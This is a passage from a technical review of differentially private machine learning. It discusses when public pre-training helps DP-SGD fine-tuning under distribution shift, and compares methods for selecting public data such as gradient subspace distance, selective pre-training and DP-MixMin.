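This failure comes from DP-SGD rather than the privacy guarantee, which at ε = 13 would allow a single record to raise the probability of an answer by a factor of about 440,000. A fact that occurs in very few records contributes little to the average gradient and appears mostly as a deviation from it. Clipping limits how much those records can change the model, and the noise can easily hide what remains of their effect. Pre-training can make the gradients of different examples more similar for grammar and style, but not for a fact that only a few examples contain. If the variance explanation is right, the gradients of common and rare facts should respond differently to pre-training. Researchers could check this by measuring them separately in this experiment.

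## When does pre-training fail to help, and how is suitable public data chosen?

Pre-training can teach a model only what the public data contains. The public data did not include the invented facts in the last experiment, and private fine-tuning mostly failed to add them. Standard benchmarks seldom test such cases because their public and private datasets are very similar. When the two differ, which is called distribution shift, pre-training can help much less or even do harm. The choice of public data then matters more, and several methods use the private data to guide it.

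### The case against the usual benchmarks

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question both the usefulness and the privacy of models pre-trained on web data and fine-tuned on sensitive data. On usefulness, they note that every CIFAR-10 class is also in ImageNet. A model pre-trained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes, so private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 mostly adapts it to smaller, blurrier pictures. Higher scores on such a benchmark may therefore reflect better non-private feature learning rather than better private learning.

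They expect real private data to resemble the web much less. Their example is PatchCamelyon (PCam), a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with and without tumours. BASIC-L, a model trained on web images and their captions, classified 59.6% of these images correctly without training on them, while guessing would give about 50%.

The overlap between public and private classes also biases the benchmarks in favor of the variance explanation. If the classes coincide, the pre-trained features already group the private examples correctly, so per-sample gradients should agree especially well. The benchmark results therefore can't show how well the gradients agree when the private classes are absent from the public data.

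The paper's main objection concerns privacy. People post information for particular purposes, such as an email address on a research article, and others post things about them without asking. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity. Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million web images from which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn, had problems serious enough that its creators withdrew it. Since private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pre-training data, Tramèr and colleagues fear that calling the resulting model "privacy-preserving" would damage trust in other uses of differential privacy, such as censuses. They suggest pre-training on carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have explicitly agreed to this use. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining*, Kamath adds that developers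 should stop sorting data into just "public" and "private".

Another problem is that public pre-training works best with very large models, which often don't fit on a phone, so users have to send their private data to a company's servers. MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, has about 25 million weights, while the language models in the private fine-tuning studies were 100 to 10,000 times larger.

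### Transfer to unfamiliar images

*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) answered the objection about benchmarks with three tasks that its public model could not already do well. The model was a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images. Given only the class names, it classifies 93.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly, but it does no better than guessing on PCam and on fMoW, a set of satellite images in 62 classes. It does somewhat better on RESISC45, which has satellite images in 45 classes. The table shows accuracy without privacy.

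| Training | PCam | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 51.2% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| From scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Linear probing | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |

Thaker and colleagues then trained privately at values of ε from 0.3 to 5. Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on all three tasks, and both were more accurate than training from scratch. On RESISC45, linear probing was up to 67 percentage points more accurate than training from scratch. At small values of ε, training from scratch was about 10% accurate on the two satellite tasks.

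However, the training settings disadvantaged the methods that train more weights. All runs used batches of 32 images, which is very small for DP-SGD. With σ = 1 and 86 million weights, the noise vector is about 290 times as long as the longest possible sum of 32 clipped gradients. For a linear layer with 512 features and 45 classes, it is about 5 times as long. The search also allowed linear probing at least 1,000 passes over the data and the other methods at most 10. With larger batches, the 67-point gap would probably shrink, but pre-training would very likely still help.

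Satellite images weren't completely new to the model either. They make up only 0.03% of LAION-2B, but that is still around 600,000 images. PCam is the better test of the critique because its images are medical, and pre-training helped little there. Linear probing gained at most about 4 points over training from scratch with privacy, compared with 5.3 points without it. On the restaurant descriptions, by contrast, pre-training helped ten times as much with privacy as without it.

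Thaker and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model. Each input x has d random features, and its label is

y = xᵀBα + noise.

B contains k directions that all tasks share, and α specifies how much each direction counts in a particular task. The private task can have any α, however different from those of the public tasks. The learner estimates B from many public tasks, projects the private inputs onto the estimated directions, and runs private regression on the k numbers that remain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

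k/N + k²/(N²ε²) + γ²,

where N is the number of private examples and γ the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true directions. Without public data, d takes the place of k and γ² disappears.

Suppose d = 500, k = 20 and N = 10,000, and the public data is so plentiful that γ is close to zero. At ε = 1, the bound is 0.002 with public data and 0.05 without it. At ε = 0.1, the bounds are 0.0024 and 0.30, so the ratio between them grows from about 26 to 125. Stricter privacy makes the shared directions more valuable because the privacy term grows with the square of the dimension.

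The γ² term is the weak point because it shrinks with more public data but not with more private data. Thaker and colleagues prove that no private method confined to the estimated directions can avoid it. If the private task depends on a direction that no public task used, linear probing can't learn that part of the task. The theory also assumes that public and private inputs come from the same distribution and that only their relation to the labels changes, so it doesn't cover changes in the inputs themselves, such as from holiday photographs to tissue samples.

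The projection also lowers gradient variance, although the analysis doesn't mention it. At zero weights, an example's gradient is −yx. If the true weights have length 1 and the label noise has variance 1, the relative gradient variance is √(2d + 1). In the example above, reducing 500 dimensions to the correct 20 lowers it from 32 to 6.4. In this model, reducing the dimension and bringing the gradients into closer agreement are the same change, so the projection's success isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

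### When the pre-trained features are wrong

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* covers a more harmful kind of shift. It considers images made of two patches, one with a feature that reveals the class and one with random noise. The features of the two classes are orthogonal vectors of equal length. A small network first learns these features from public data without privacy, then trains with DP-SGD on data in which both features are rotated by an angle θ.

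At 90 degrees, the feature of class 1 points where the feature of class 2 used to point, so the network confidently assigns class-1 images to class 2. The turned feature of class 2 matches neither of the old ones, so there the network can only guess. Ignoring the noise patches, the network's starting loss on the private data is

½ ln(1 + e^(−a cos θ)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(a(sin θ − cos θ))),

where a measures how strongly the network responds to the features it learned. For a = 5, the loss is 0.007 at 0 degrees, 0.36 at 45 degrees and 2.85 at 90 degrees. A network that gives both classes the same probability has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Beyond roughly 53 degrees, then, the pre-trained network starts out worse than an undecided one. Stronger pre-training makes this worse: at 60 degrees, doubling a to 10 raises the starting loss from 1.03 to 1.85.

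The bound on the loss after private fine-tuning multiplies this starting loss by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, then adds one term for the limited amount of data and another for the privacy noise. Neither term depends on θ, so a starting loss higher than that of a random start gives a higher bound. The paper concludes that pre-training can be worse than training from scratch, but comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that the trained networks differ. The disadvantage also fades with longer training, though under a fixed privacy guarantee more steps require more noise.

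The experiments support the first part of the claim, that accuracy falls as the angle grows. The researchers pre-trained networks on ordinary images, rotated the test images, and used some of the rotated images for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

| Data and network | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
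| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The ResNet-18 did much better than the small network on upright images but worse on images rotated by 45 degrees or more. The formula predicts this for a more confident model, although the ResNet-18 also has more weights and so receives more noise. Rotating an image also differs from rotating the features inside a network.

Testing the second part of the claim, that pre-training can be worse than a random start, would require training from scratch on the same rotated images, which the table does not include. The small network reached 58% when trained privately from scratch on upright CIFAR-10 images, more than the pre-trained version reached at 45 degrees. But training from scratch could use all 50,000 training images, while fine-tuning had only part of the 10,000 test images.

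Image generation is a clearer case of harm. In *From Easy to Hard*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on private datasets at ε = 1, starting either from random weights or from a warm-up on ImageNet. They judged the results partly by training a classifier on the generated images and testing it on real ones. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, the ImageNet warm-up lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.4% on average. The warm-up made the generated images look more like the real ones by a standard measure, but it did not help the models capture the differences between classes.

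The ImageNet warm-up helped with photographs of celebrities, possibly because ImageNet contains faces. It raised accuracy on tissue images from Camelyon only from 81.1% to about 81.8%.

Li and colleagues propose a warm-up that needs no public data. They average random groups of private images, add noise to each average to protect privacy, and pre-train the model on 50 to 500 of these blurry pictures. This uses a little of the privacy budget, but the pictures come from the right distribution. On Fashion-MNIST, the warm-up raised accuracy from 73.6% to 82.1%.

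### Comparing gradient directions

A developer with several candidate public datasets could pre-train a model on each one, fine-tune them all privately, and keep the best. Each trial costs computation and also reveals something about the private data. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, propose a cheaper score that needs only one batch from each dataset:

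1. Take a batch of private and a batch of public examples and give them all random labels.
2. Compute the per-sample gradients of both batches for the same model, before training.
3. For each batch, find the k main directions of its gradients.
4. Measure the angles between the two sets of directions, and choose the public dataset with the smallest distance.

The angles θ₁ to θ_k come from matching the two sets as closely as possible, one pair of directions at a time. The distance is √(k − Σ cos² θᵢ). With k = 2, it is 0 if the two sets span the same plane and 1.41 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. If the sets share one direction and the remaining pair is 60 degrees apart, it is 0.87.

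The theory behind the score applies to methods such as AdaMix, which project private gradients onto the main directions of public gradients during training. The more these directions differ from the main directions of the private gradients, the more of the private gradient the projection removes. For convex losses, Gu and colleagues prove a bound on the final loss that grows with this difference.

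One test of this used ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays, and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 64.9% with no public data, 66.6% with another set of chest X-rays as public data, and 69.0% with public images from ChestX-ray14 itself. With CIFAR-100 it was 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Across the three public datasets, the AUC fell as the distance rose, from 0.15 for ChestX-ray14 to 0.36 for the other X-rays and 0.55 for CIFAR-100. Unsuitable public data can therefore be much worse than none, at least when the algorithm uses it to filter gradients at every step.

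Gu and colleagues report that the score is also useful for choosing pre-training data, even though pre-training doesn't involve any such projection. Measuring it once before training seems to be enough, because the ranking of the datasets hardly changed while a ResNet20 was trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking was also stable across architectures, so a developer can compute the scores with a small network and use them to choose data for a large one.

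Of the methods for choosing public data, this one comes closest to measuring gradient variance, because it uses per-sample gradients. But it compares only their main directions and ignores how long or how similar the gradients are, so two datasets can have a distance of zero and very different values of τ. The random labels also make the prediction errors roughly cancel, which leaves the average gradient close to zero and makes the relative gradient variance uninformative. The same calculation could give a useful measurement of relative gradient variance if it used the true labels and a pre-trained model.

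### Selecting text with a private classifier

Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, choose individual passages from one large public collection instead of choosing between whole datasets. They were interested in small models for uses such as text prediction in email programs, where speed matters. A small model can absorb only so much: with 21 million weights, pre-training on a random 15% of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, worked as well as pre-training on all of it. It therefore makes sense to spend that limited capacity on the most relevant text. The method has four steps:

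1. Train a classifier with DP-SGD to tell private text from public text, using five times as many public examples as private ones.
2. Score all the public text and keep the passages that look most like the private text.
3. Pre-train a small language model on this selection without privacy.
4. Fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD.

The classifier and the fine-tuning both use the private data, so both count towards the privacy budget. In the main experiment, the private data came from about half a million emails by Enron employees. The total ε was 7.3, and the classifier alone had an ε of 0.7.

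The classifier used to select passages from OpenWebText told emails and web pages apart almost perfectly, so most of the selected passages must still have looked unlike email, but they were closer to email than average. Of the 100 most common nouns in the emails, 28 were also among the 100 most common in OpenWebText, while 39 were among the 100 most common in a selected tenth of it. After private fine-tuning, a model with 82 million weights pre-trained on selected text performed as well as one with 124 million weights and ordinary pre-training.

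At ε = 4, the method also improved accuracy on two GLUE tasks compared with pre-training on all the public text. On film reviews (SST-2), accuracy rose by 4.6 points for a model with 5 million weights and by 3.7 points for one with 44 million. The gains on MNLI were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.8 points, perhaps because its sentences resemble the Wikipedia text in the public data.

When Yu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without privacy, selecting the public text helped less. So better-matched public text, like pre-training itself, seems to be especially valuable for private training. Lower gradient variance could be the reason, but so could a better starting loss or features that tolerate noise. The classifier ranks text by how much it resembles the private data, not by its effect on gradients.

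### Learning a mixture of public datasets

DP-MixMin, a method from October 2026, addresses the case in which several public datasets are each partly useful. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, use part of the private data to learn how much weight each public source should get. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Train a separate model on each public source, without using private data.
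2. Set aside 10–30% of the private data and record every model's predictions on it.
3. Find the mixture of these predictions that fits the private labels best. The algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts them with a variant of DP-SGD.
4. Pre-train a new model on the public sources in the proportions given by the weights.
5. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

The developer can train one model on each data source and mix their predictions, rather than train a new model for every possible mixture of the data. Suppose that, for a certain kind of X-ray, 80% of the labels are positive in one source and 20% in another. A perfect model trained on equal parts of both would predict 50%, the average of the two separate models' predictions. This method is exact only if both sources contain the same kinds of inputs and the separate models make the best possible predictions.

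The search is also easy to make private. It adjusts only one weight per source, 14 or 16 in the experiments, so the noise has few dimensions. The third and fifth steps use disjoint sets of private records, so if each step has ε = 1, the whole procedure also has ε = 1. Splitting the records this way leaves less data for fine-tuning.

In the X-ray experiments, the private data was again ChestX-ray14, with one yes-or-no task for each of 14 conditions. The public data was either CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, two other chest X-ray collections with their own 14 labels each. Chen and colleagues treated each label as a source, so the weights determined which labels the model learned from rather than which images. They compared the method with a random start and with equal weights for all labels. The table shows the average AUC over the 14 tasks, from 0 to 1.

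| Pre-training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 0.636 | 0.656 | 0.675 |
| CheXpert, equal weights | 0.670 | 0.687 | 0.701 |
| CheXpert, DP-MixMin | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| MIMIC-CXR, equal weights | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| MIMIC-CXR, DP-MixMin | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With CheXpert at ε = 1, the learned weights improved on equal weights by an average of 0.037, the largest gain, and roughly doubled the benefit of pre-training. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the AUC was 0.669 with a random start, 0.710 with equal weights and 0.872 with DP-MixMin. For lung nodules and hernias, pre-training on CheXpert with equal weights was slightly worse than a random start, though within the variation between runs. So pre-training can be close to useless if the labels are wrong for the task, even when the public images are exactly the right kind.

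Cardiomegaly is also one of the labels in CheXpert, which is the sort of overlap that Tramèr and colleagues criticise. But overlap can't explain the whole result, because the learned weights gained 0.040 over equal weights on seven common conditions with a direct match in CheXpert and still gained 0.034 on seven rare or poorly matched ones. The baselines did not include a pre-trained model without fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the private data contributed.

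For text, Chen and colleagues used Enron emails from 148 people as the private data and treated all of one person's emails as a single record. The public data consisted of 16 parts of The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. At ε = 1, a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 16.8 with DP-MixMin, 16% lower than the 19.9 it reached when the 16 parts were weighted equally. At ε = 5, the reduction was 14%. The best result at ε = 1 came from setting aside 30% of the private data to choose the mixture. Setting aside only 10% gave a perplexity of 18.0, so choosing better public data helped more here than fine-tuning on additional private examples. The text experiments didn't include a randomly initialized model, so they don't show how much pre-training helped overall.

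On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, DP-MixMin lowered perplexity by 13% at ε = 1. With equal weights, perplexity fell only from 14.05 at ε = 1 to 14.02 at ε = 5. Noise evidently was not limiting that model's performance, so the gain on this dataset probably has little to do with tolerance to noise.

Chen and colleagues criticise both gradient subspace distance and selective pre-training. Gradient subspace distance can't choose between the labels in CheXpert, because they all belong to the same images. The method replaces the real labels with random ones, which makes the sources identical and the distance between them zero. Chen and colleagues also object that Gu and colleagues proposed a private version of the score but never tested it in a complete private pipeline. They criticise selective pre-training because its advantage disappears for a model with 355 million weights,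 where selected text and the full collection give the same perplexity.

The first criticism applies only to sources that share their inputs, since the distance can still compare separate collections of images. The last criticism is accurate but a little harsh, because the selected 15% of the text matched the full collection. The two Enron experiments used different public data and privacy guarantees, so they don't show which method is better.

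A privacy test of DP-MixMin is relevant to all such methods. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the final weights and tries to tell whether a particular record influenced them. With noise, the attack never showed an ε above 0.13, well below the guaranteed limit of 1. Without noise, it showed an ε of up to 5.6, even though the output was just 14 numbers. Gu and colleagues expect little harm from computing their distance without privacy protection, since it uses a single batch. The test involved a different method, but it suggests that their expectation should be checked.

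None of the three methods measures or targets gradient variance. DP-MixMin may lower it indirectly, because it looks for public data from which a model can predict the private labels well, and smaller errors produce smaller gradients. The X-ray experiments would be well suited to testing the variance explanation, because they include 14 tasks with three kinds of starting weights for each public collection, and the benefit of pre-training ranges from nothing to 0.2. Measuring the relative gradient variance at each starting point would show whether it predicts the AUC after private fine-tuning better than the starting loss or the Hessian trace does.
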